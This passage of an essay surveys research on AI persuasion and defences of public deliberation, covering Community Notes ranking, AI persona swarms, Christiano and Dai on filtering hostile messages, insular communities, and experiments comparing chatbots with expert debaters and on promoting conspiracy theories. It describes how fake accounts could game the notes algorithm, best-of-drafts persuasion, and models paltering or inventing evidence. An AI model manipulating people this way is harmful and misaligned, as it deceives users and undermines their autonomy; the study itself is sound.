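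The ranking rule treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

*predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)*

A program looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. It estimates people's positions from their past ratings, without using any data on who is on the left or the right, yet those positions closely match that division. Whether a note appears depends only on its helpfulness score. The official code still computed this score in May 2026, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

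In a simplified example, six equally generous people rate two notes. Four lean left (position −1) and two lean right (position +1). The general average is 0.2, and a note needs a score above 0.4.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | (1.0 + 0.0) ÷ 2 − 0.2 = 0.30 | No |
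| Note B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | (0.5 + 1.0) ÷ 2 − 0.2 = 0.55 | Yes |

Each note has four supporters, but the rule attributes much of the support for note A to that note's slant. Forty more left-leaning supporters would leave A's score at 0.30. The real system also pulls every score toward zero, which mostly affects notes with few ratings.

The notes slow the spread of posts that carry them. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) followed 237,677 posts, shared more than 431 million times, and compared how sharing changed over time for posts with and without a visible note. Notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. An earlier study on the platform itself, cited in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025), found a reduction of up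 to 34%.

The delay removes much of this benefit. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while half of a typical post's shares happen within 6.25 hours. If the number of shares still to come keeps halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of shares have happened by the time the median note appears. Cutting the remainder by 62% would prevent only about 8% of all shares.

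Most Community Notes on X never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes written up to July 2024. X displayed 10% of them but later withdrew almost a third of those, so only about 7% stayed up. Polish speakers got even less protection, as only 5.83% of notes in Polish earned a helpful rating in the data that *Community Notes* (2025) analyzed. During the British riots of summer 2024, users rarely saw any notes, according to research by the think tank Demos described in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

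AI could increase the speed and reach of fact-checking. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI's notes more favorably on average, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. This was probably because X let the AI start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Writing notes faster will not help much if they still have to wait for human ratings.

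Arora and colleagues propose reusing notes that raters have already approved. They took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found that 41% also appeared on Bluesky, a rival network. For nearly half of the 916 matching posts, a suitable note existed before the post did. But only about 73% of the notes that their automated system attached fit the post.

The evidence on deterrence is discouraging so far. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) finds that people who receive a note do not noticeably change their later behavior, and *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* finds that their followers stay with them. Notes might deter more if they covered nearly every misleading post, since at present such a post will probably not get one. But existing notes have not produced the shift to general honesty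 that Forethought hopes for.

### Warnings before the attempt

An advance warning, sometimes called a prebunk, teaches people to recognize a manipulative technique before they meet it. It relies on people to spot the technique themselves, but it can cover techniques that involve no false claim. For example, a short film could show how a storyteller makes a group look treacherous by reporting only its betrayals. The film could use an invented group so that viewers' loyalties don't interfere with the lesson.

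Schroeder and colleagues recommend prebunking campaigns but give no figures for their effect. The closest evidence at hand comes from Orchinik and Rand, whose one-paragraph warning roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect within a single session, but people may forget a warning long before they need it.

Warnings in schools, broadcasts and advertisements could reach people who would never install an advisor, but they would help only those who remember them. If one person in ten remembers a warning, and it halves the effect of manipulation on those people, the average effect across the population falls by only 5%.

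### When the crowd is fake

A false impression of what other people think can mislead a society, as can false claims. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people's opinions depend more on what those around them seem to think than on evidence. They warn of malicious AI swarms, which are sets of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different styles, adjust to the responses they get, and work across platforms with little human oversight.

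Earlier campaigns were much cruder. In 2016, when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits that cost and speed placed on such campaigns. They present the harm to democracy as a conditional projection, so it does not yet have the kind of evidence that the notes have.

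A small swarm of AI personas could mislead a town's residents about what their neighbors think. Suppose 300 residents each post once a week in a local online group, and 90 of them, or 30%, think that strangers are not the town's concern. An operator adds 60 personas that express this view and post ten times a week each. The group now has 900 posts a week, and 690 of them, or 77%, support that view. If every post were a sincere-sounding opinion about local priorities, a fact-checker would have nothing to correct, and a resident who cared about strangers would think she was in a small minority.

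Proof of personhood would make these accounts harder to create. Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to look continuously for coordination, meaning patterns that independent people would be unlikely to produce. For example, the 60 personas may write in different styles but take up each new theme within the same hour, week after week. Platforms can look for such patterns without judging whether the posts are true or the values good, just as courts can apply a legal rule about methods of influence without making those judgments.

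Attackers will learn to imitate the irregular timing of real social movements, so Schroeder and colleagues aim to make AI swarms more expensive to run and easier to detect, without expecting to stop all of them. They suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms and giving users optional shields that mark or hide suspicious posts.

Acting early matters more for values than for facts. AI swarms could stay in a community for long periods and gradually alter its language, symbols and identity. If an operator ran 60 accounts there for two years and then withdrew, some residents would have adopted the view those accounts presented as the community's own. They would repeat it sincerely, and their children might learn it from them. Deleting the accounts at that point would not remove the consensus, because it would have become real. Swarms can also flood the web with material that later AI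 models learn from, so personal AI advisors could learn the same false picture of what people think.

### True statements from an honest source

Suppose a campaigner in the woman's town publishes an accurate story every week about a foreigner who cheated a local family, because he believes that people should look after their own. He writes under his own name, is verified as a person, and works alone, and his photos carry valid provenance records. His stories contain no false claims for a note to correct, and the reliability tracker gives him an excellent score, which may make him more persuasive. The rhetoric highlighter could flag a loaded phrase, but it would miss the main source of his influence, which is that he leaves out other stories, such as those about foreigners who treated local families fairly.

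The existing notes are almost entirely about facts. Arora and colleagues collected 353 text-based claims with published notes from one week in May 2026, and set aside only 11 as having "no factual content". The ranking rule reinforces this focus, because a note that objected to the campaigner's values would probably divide raters and score as poorly as Note A.

Defenders of these measures can answer that the measures also expose how a campaign works, including its coordination and funding, and that this protects values without correcting anyone's facts. If readers learned that the campaigner was one of 40 writers paid by a single organization to tell the same kind of story, they would have reason to discount what looked like 40 separate judgments. Schroeder and colleagues describe a cheap commercial market for influence operations and want platforms to deny such campaigns revenue, publish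 audited figures on bot traffic, and quickly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated behavior. They also want safeguards to apply to political parties and officeholders. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment, telling people about a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect on their policy views, which gives the defenders' answer some support.

Selective emphasis is harder to expose, but a shared tool could measure it. Suppose a local news site runs 40 stories about fraud in a year, 30 of them about foreigners, while court records show that foreigners committed 20 of the town's 200 frauds. The tool could show readers that foreigners account for 75% of the stories and 10% of the frauds, and let them draw their own conclusions. The site's editors might reply that the foreigners' frauds were larger, or that other papers ignored them. Someone has to choose which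 comparison the tool shows, and that choice can also be slanted.

This reply works against concealed campaigns but largely fails against the honest campaigner. If he openly states his aim, though, and his readers can easily find the other stories, his work is close to honest persuasion, and a defense that silenced him would prevent honest changes of mind. The more serious gap is in private conversation. The companion chatbot told its stories to one woman at a time, so volunteers couldn't attach notes and there was no crowd to detect. Forethought's proposal for public tests of AI systems would help more here. Its "flip tests" resemble the paired messages that an advisor could send the chatbot, but testers would publish the results.

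### Who runs the checks

People have a reason to try to take control of a system that determines which notes, accounts and sources the public trusts. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate an inconvenient note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. The request may not have caused this, but the investigation found at least twenty other cases in which this channel and a second one urged followers to rate notes.

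AI personas could do this more discreetly by first spending months building up ordinary left-leaning or right-leaning rating histories. A rule that rewards agreement between opponents relies on evidence that they really are opponents, so fake histories would make it less reliable. In the example above, eight fake left-leaning accounts that rated Note B unhelpful would lower its score to 0.38 and hide it. Eight fake right-leaning accounts that rated Note A helpful would raise its score to 0.70 and publish it.

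The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* also warns that crowd notes assume independent contributors who act in good faith, and that coordinated networks could use the notes for manipulation. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, advises the company not to expand the notes to countries with a history of such networks until it has data showing that its safeguards work, or to repressive states until it can show that contributors' identities are safe.

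The board's worry about majorities matters even without an attacker. X's rule measures disagreement along a single dimension, so a note can pass if the main camps agree, even when it misrepresents a minority that differs from them on another dimension. If left and right in some country both look down on the same ethnic group, the rule counts their agreement as a sign of quality. Values that the main camps already share would get a small but constant advantage over the views of people trying to change those values, which is a weak form of lock-in.

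Coordination detectors carry a similar risk. Moral reformers often start as a small group repeating one message, so genuine movements can look like swarms in the data. A government that disliked a movement could have the movement's accounts labeled as fake. Schroeder and colleagues regard official counter-messaging by AI agents as perhaps the most dangerous defense they discuss, since a government could use it to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow it only under independent oversight, with public criteria and clear labels on every message.

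Openness is the best available check on whoever is in charge. X publishes its ranking code and the notes' status history, which let outside researchers measure the delays and disappearances. Meta plans to release comparable data, according to the Oversight Board. Outsiders can audit a published rule and use the ratings data to look for coordinated voting, but they cannot make a platform fix what they find. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring platforms revenue, and that domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of manipulation. The companies and governments that would have to protect the information environment compete for attention and votes, so one that gives up a manipulative method may lose to a rival that keeps it.

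## Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed letting competition continue while keeping it away from what he calls deliberation, in which people learn about the world, talk to one another, settle disagreements and decide what they want. Competition includes making money, running ads, managing political campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to rely on whichever AI is available first, whether or not they would choose either after thinking it over.

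### Letting AI do the competing

In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob compete with each other but have not yet worked out what they want. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice thinks people owe strangers as much as neighbors, and Bob thinks they owe strangers very little. Each asks an aligned AI, meaning one that does what its user wants, to earn money, keep its user safe, and fight if necessary. Alice and Bob then think and talk at a comfortable pace, perhaps for years. Once they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use the influence the systems have gathered. If the systems shield them well enough, Alice and Bob's conclusions will not depend on who competed best.

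People can already separate deliberation from competition to a small extent by competing now and planning to reflect later, but years of competing will have changed them by the time they start reflecting.

The plan requires less of Alice and Bob than a pause in competition would. A real pause would have to stop economic development as well as war, because growth can give one side an advantage later. Christiano does not dismiss a pause, but he thinks it is uncertain enough that people will probably need a stopgap.

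The plan also differs from fixing values. An AGI that enforces a constitution follows values settled at the start, whereas Alice's AI holds resources for her while she deliberates. If she decides in the eighth year that Bob was right about strangers, it will follow her new instructions.

All of this requires AI systems that are reliably on their users' side. Without them, Christiano expects that people will have to empower AI systems with goals of their own to keep up, and that society will end up pursuing whatever goals the most capable systems tend to have.

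Even a loyal AI may have to keep interrupting its user's deliberation with questions. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that competition grows stranger as technology advances, so an AI will face situations where its user's wishes are unclear. Suppose Bob's AI offers an alliance on condition that Alice never spends anything abroad. Her AI cannot respond sensibly without knowing how much she cares about strangers, which is what she wanted time to work out. If she received enough such offers, she would end up thinking about whatever questions the competition raised.

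Competition can also decide the outcome before Alice and Bob finish their argument. If Alice's AI controls nine-tenths of what the two own after five years, she has little reason to compromise with Bob. Both might have preferred to promise each other fair treatment before either knew who would win. Christiano suggests a minimal early agreement, for instance that neither will look at the result of the competition until they have reached a fuller agreement. He calls such ideas weird and has no complete answer, but this problem worries him less than persuasion does.

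### Talking to the other side

Persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs to talk to Bob because he knows things she does not, because a good argument for his view may come only from someone who takes it seriously, and because people who talk to nobody tend to become unbalanced. But the same conversation lets Bob exploit her fears and choose which facts to mention. It also gives each of them a reason to become smarter faster than the other, even if that means relying on an AI they don't fully trust. Christiano says aligned AI does not solve this problem, and he does not expect anyone to separate deliberation from competition completely. He offers some partial remedies, most of which came from years of discussion with Wei Dai.

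Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time. They could still trade, but they could not really learn from each other, because separation blocks Bob's best evidence as fully as it blocks his manipulation. If Bob's community includes people who grew up on foreign aid and thought it did harm, Alice will reach her conclusions about strangers without hearing from those people.

They could instead agree early on not to manipulate each other or race ahead. This would let them keep talking, but they would first have to define manipulation. Bob could obey a ban on lying and still manipulate Alice by sending her true stories only about ungrateful strangers. Larger groups offer more chances to exploit the rules or dodge enforcement, and if Alice suspects Bob of shaping the agreement to suit himself, they may be unable to reach one. Dai remarked that in a sane civilization many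 people would be studying how to write and enforce such agreements, and that he knew of almost nobody who was. Christiano partly agreed. He thought the value at stake in bad deliberation was comparable to that in AI alignment, and guessed that work on deliberation received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

If Alice and Bob separate, they will eventually have to meet again, and either may have decided while apart to treat the other as an opponent. Christiano suggests that they could share detailed records of their time apart. A verified record would show that nobody had edited Bob's history, but not that his thinking had gone well. The companion chatbot's log, for example, was complete and accurate, and no single evening in it looked wrong. Alice's records would also give Bob an excellent guide to how to influence her. Alternatively, each could join a new community that both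 trust because they know how it was built, but they would have to choose its builders together while they still distrust each other.

If every remedy fails, people will probably end up in small groups that trust only their own members. Another commenter thought such groups could still deliberate well internally but couldn't pass on what they learned, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a new moral argument was an insight or an attack.

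### Whether thinking needs competition

Dai's deeper objection is that people may not know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. On his account, modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because other societies were conquered, feared conquest or wanted the same living standards. Without that pressure, standards could drift as fashions do, because people use beliefs, like clothes, partly to show which group they belong to. New media can also disrupt standards without anyone intending it. As evidence, Dai described how several people close to him became certain that the 2020 US election had been stolen, and he could not persuade them otherwise. He had thought one of them sensible enough to trust with much of his money.

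Christiano shares some of this worry. Competition now removes some bad habits of thought, and he is often glad that it does. In a fully protected world, a community with terrible standards of evidence would keep its resources, and everyone else could only wait for it to recover. But he sees little evidence that societies go wrong permanently. Dai replied that nobody can observe the far future and that the current decline is severe, and he asked what would make people recover from it.

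Dai thought that we would probably lose more than half of the future's potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that we would lose 10% to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but do little about the second, which would make competition worth about 5% of the future's potential value. Neither man derived his figures from data, but the figures show that the two mostly disagree about how often people recover from bad ideas without outside pressure.

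Competition is probably a much better check on factual beliefs than on values. A community that rejects engineering will lose money and wars to one that accepts it, but a community that stops caring about strangers suffers no such loss and may even gain an advantage from what it saves. Competition also produced the companion chatbot, whose maker rewarded long sessions to keep customers. So Dai's argument gives a good reason to keep some outside pressure on how people reason, but a weak reason to let competition decide what they care about. Christiano would like to keep competition where it is safe, for example between states trying to be good places to live.

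### Avoiding hostile messages without living in a bubble

In a separate exchange, Dai asked how people could avoid adversarial content without shutting themselves in an "info bubble" with trusted humans and AI systems. Christiano answered that attackers usually cannot force anyone to read a message, just as people today rarely encounter bullets. He would ignore strangers, and automated systems would screen most messages and tell him what effect the sender intended. Senders would also post deposits or accept legal liability, and would lose money if he later judged that a message had harmed him. He compared the arrangement to computer security, where some people are more careful than others. Those who are easiest to manipulate, probably including the woman with the chatbot, would lose their influence over the future for a while, but he expected many of them to regain it later through states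 that still cared about their welfare.

Dai then described a harder attack, in which someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the sender's name, over a long period, until Christiano adopts some moral theory and begins to spread it. Every message reads like ordinary conversation about ethics. Dai could imagine a filter that predicts what an unmanipulated friend might say and treats anything else as suspicious, but people change their minds in unexpected ways. Dai's own AI might warn him that voicing a sincere new opinion would make Christiano's AI more likely to block him, and he might keep the opinion to himself. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters had been built to predict. If the filters were wrong, people could hardly cooperate to improve them, since any proposed change might be part of an attack.

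Christiano would rather have the filter judge a message's effect than guess whether its sender had been compromised. He thought an equally capable defender could usually recognize a manipulative message. Dai doubts that defenders will be as capable as attackers, because he expects AI to learn attack more easily than defense. Christiano also conceded that a defender may struggle when an attacker drafts several natural replies and sends only the most persuasive one. Because the defender never sees the other drafts, it may be unable to tell whether Christiano is moving toward a conclusion because of that selection or because the conclusion is right.

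His main answer was to postpone the hardest moral arguments until after the most dangerous period of technological change. This shortens the time people need strict filters, but it relies on their cooperation. He was more worried that people would keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them than that communities would fail to regain trust in one another afterwards.

Dai has since become more pessimistic. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he suggests that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning good. He lists AI persuasion alongside other risks, including AI welfare and concentrated power, and thinks at least one of them probably cannot be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. He would use some of that time to work on metaphilosophy. Christiano's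 proposal was meant to avoid relying on such a pause.

### When the shelter closes

People who feel threatened may not wait for philosophers to finish deliberating. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that ideologies already grow partly by keeping their members and spreading to their members' children, but do both imperfectly. Persuasive AI could make them much better at both, which helps explain the isolated groups in Barnes's pessimistic scenario. Many people already want their children to stay on their side. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about a quarter of people in the UK and about 40% in the US said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married a supporter of the other main party.

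In a 2025 essay about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes how this could happen even if much else goes well. He assumes that AI does not take over, no one person seizes power, everyone shares in the wealth, and governments leave families about as free to isolate themselves as they are now. In his scenario, the outside world still becomes more frightening because AI can study each person and design messages for them, so parents who want to keep their children away from it are right to be scared.

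Capable AI also makes it easy to isolate a community from mainstream culture. Parents who avoid that culture today have to vet every book and friend, and their children may later lack credentials and contacts. With AI, parents could order ten thousand good novels that reflect their values, a tutor that teaches advanced calculus and never mentions evolution, and a monitor that reads every message. If nobody needs a job, the children lose little by not knowing the mainstream. If medicine also ends death from old age, the elders who made the rules never have to hand over control to a new generation.

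Small changes in retention have large effects over time. Suppose 15% of each generation leaves a community, nobody joins, and those who leave have families the same size as those who stay. About 44% of the fifth generation will still belong. If AI cuts departures to 1%, the figure is 95%.

Shlegeris is not confident that events will go this way, and people who discussed his essay raised several objections. One person doubted that anybody would sell a chatbot that kept its users from ever talking to an honest one, so most people would eventually meet an honest chatbot that could patiently help them out of a bad situation. Shlegeris replied that a family has good reason to have its own AI monitor conversations with any outside chatbot, since some of those chatbots will be trying to rob them. The family can't tell an honest outside chatbot from a skilled manipulator.

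Others expected AI companies' rules for their models to prevent such complete shields, because those rules call for objectivity. But a commenter who had read OpenAI's rules thought they would let parents use a tutor that taught the Earth was 6,000 years old. Even if one company refused, customers could pay another. Governments could require every AI to expose its users to other views, but Shlegeris finds it illiberal for a central authority to decide how everyone must reflect.

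He also rejects the hope that people would open up if they thought carefully enough. He thinks many would rather keep a belief central to who they are than commit to believing whatever they would conclude if better informed. If a very capable AI disagreed with their faith, they would switch to another AI. This seems true of many people, not only religious ones. Secular parents could build the same shield against religion, as could a family that wanted its children never to doubt that strangers matter.

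### What keeps a shelter open

Alice's retreat and the homeschoolers' shield both keep hostile persuaders out. The retreat protects Alice without locking in her values, because she can still change her mind and act on the change. The shield becomes a small-scale form of lock-in when family members lose that ability.

The most basic safeguard is a usable right to leave. A young woman who wants to leave an enclave needs money that its leaders do not control, somewhere to live, and an AI that will help her go without first reporting her. Even a strict life can meet this condition. In most countries, a monk who breaks his vows can walk out of the monastery. Christiano's preferred remedy for bad deliberation has a similar aim. He would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could help people make, because he thinks the larger share of the avoidable danger comes from their new ability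 to lock in a poor view. An adult could then ask her AI to screen out arguments against her faith this year, but not to enforce that request against her own later wishes. The drawback is that this overrides what some people sincerely want.

A right to leave does little for people who don't know there is anywhere else to go, so shelters also need contact with outsiders, on dates their leaders cannot postpone. If a community reopens only when its leaders judge the world safe, it may never reopen, because frightened leaders will keep finding reasons to wait. For children, contact could mean spending several weeks a year with a family that lives differently. This is probably safer than letting in every message, since a host family has less skill and less data than a persuasive AI. But hosts can manipulate too, and children would learn little if leaders arranged visits only with friendly neighbors.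 An independent body could instead match children at random with volunteer families it has checked.

Guardians also need limits on what they may block. As with legal rules about manipulation, the workable rule is to let them block content for its methods but not for its conclusions. Parents could block a companion app that grows colder whenever their daughter mentions outsiders, but not a letter in which her cousin explains why he left. They also could not hide from her that the filter exists. A young child needs more protection than this allows, so the limits on parents would have to become stricter as she grows up. By 16, for instance, she might be able to see a list of what the filter had removed and ask an independent adult to review it.

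Somebody has to enforce these conditions, and a government could abuse them to break up minorities it dislikes. This would be harder if the same conditions applied to every community, including the government's own schools and the country as a whole. A state that filters its citizens' news and refuses them passports is itself a closed shelter.

The conditions also expose people to some manipulation, and the risk depends on how persuasive the AIs outside are. If they are only somewhat more persuasive than a good salesman, a few weeks of contact a year carry little risk. But if a short conversation could permanently change what a visitor cares about, even careful parents might reasonably refuse.

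## What experiments show about the power of AI persuasion

Experiments give a partial measure of how far an AI can change people's minds. In a typical one, a participant rates her agreement with a statement, talks to a chatbot that argues for or against it, and rates her agreement again. Chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled humans in typed conversation. But most of the change fades within months, and the main experiments measured opinions about policies, candidates or facts rather than what people care about.

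### Three thresholds from 2021

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in 2021, Barnes defined three levels of persuasive ability concretely enough to compare with later evidence:

- Highly competent persuasion: a person learns that she is about to talk to an AI that may lie to her and can show her realistic fake videos. She talks to it for as long as she likes. About half the people who do this come away trusting the AI more than their other sources of information, at least for the next few days.
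- A moderately competent companion: over some months, about half its users form an emotional bond with it, and it gains the partner-like influence on their opinions described earlier.
- A moderately competent assistant: it is reliable on everyday matters that its users can check, so about half of them come to trust it over their friends on matters they can't check. They let it filter their news and become tied to that one product.

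Barnes gave the first ability a 15% chance and the other two 30% each, numbers she called "very made-up". Each is the chance that the ability would become technically possible, with about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in AI, at least a year before AI systems could plan across many fields over several months. Once AI can plan like that, she would worry more about it seizing power than about its effect on public opinion.

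### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The broadest evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, each with instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards the researchers compared participants' agreement with the position, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of people who had no persuasive conversation. The average setup moved opinion by 9.4 points. Varying the models, their training and their instructions showed what made the difference:

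| Change | Added effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
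| The same selection of drafts (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers selected drafts using a second model, which they trained to predict which reply would change the participant's mind most. Christiano had worried about an attacker who does this. The method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest computer could therefore run a model about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before.

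Personal information did surprisingly little to make the models more persuasive. However, the models received only a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. The experiments did not test anything like a companion chatbot that can draw on what a user has confided over a year.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Models did worse than those with no particular strategy when they tried to connect the issue to the participant's moral values or used deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader first draws out the other person's experiences. Across all the setups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

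Accuracy fell as a result. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since a model told to invent evidence made more of them but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs short of good ones.

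*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. This agrees with the results above about personalization but not about conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies of conversation were smaller, so those studies may have missed a three-point difference.

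Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, December 2025). They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the other person's views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* On a 100-point scale, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward her, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump one moved more than two points toward him, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports. The average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten points. Americans had probably heard so much about both candidates that a few more facts made little difference.

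David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the effect in the United States was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from traditional campaign advertisements. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, so AI persuasion can work even on people who expect it. Rand also warned, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that an argument can mislead by omission even when its claims are accurate.

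### Against champion debaters

A chatbot that moves opinion by ten points might still be no more persuasive than a skilled human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by having people discuss one of ten British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

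| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

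The researchers compared each effect with that of a chat about a non-political topic. The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI, reread their old conversations, and see what the AI would have written in their place. After using it, they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

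The AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds and keep its messages to roughly the debaters' length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the AI may have been slightly less persuasive per exchange.

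The AI seems to have outdone human persuaders by giving people more reasons than a human could type in the time, rather than by finding words that no human could resist. Participants could not tell which of the reasons were sound. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Humans may persuade better when typing does not slow them down. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), some participants watched a video of a human advocate arguing for immigration, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same side. The two were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. The model was older than those in the debating experiments, which may also explain the result.

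People can change an opinion rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. Participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity and keep the rest. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

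### Conspiracy theories in both directions

The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can do good is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, a chatbot instructed to talk believers out of a conspiracy theory weakened their belief by 20% on average across more than 2,000 people, and the change lasted at least two months. It also worked, though less well, on people who considered the theory central to their worldview. ADL, an American organization that opposes antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the facts in the chatbot's replies, and notes that the effect also occurs when people think they are talking to a human expert.

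Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested the opposite direction. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked to an AI that argued either for it or against it. The first three used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory, in points out of 100 | Change when it argued against |
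|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the average effects in the two directions were statistically indistinguishable, and the standard model's safeguards made almost no difference. The largest changes, however, were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people whose AI argued against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those whose AI argued for it.

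The effect of a misleading conversation was also easy to reverse. Immediately afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, which left people about six points more skeptical than they were before the conversation. This is encouraging, but few victims of manipulation are told about it and corrected within minutes. The correction also worked by rebutting false claims, and the woman's companion chatbot made none.

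The accuracy requirement cut the promotional effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking effect about the same. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. When it did try to promote the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The woman's chatbot did something close to this with its true stories about treacherous outsiders. The result is direct evidence that a rule against false statements would leave much of such a chatbot's influence in place.

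The fourth experiment used newer models and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in those conversations were false. When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the developers of the other three models had not done so.

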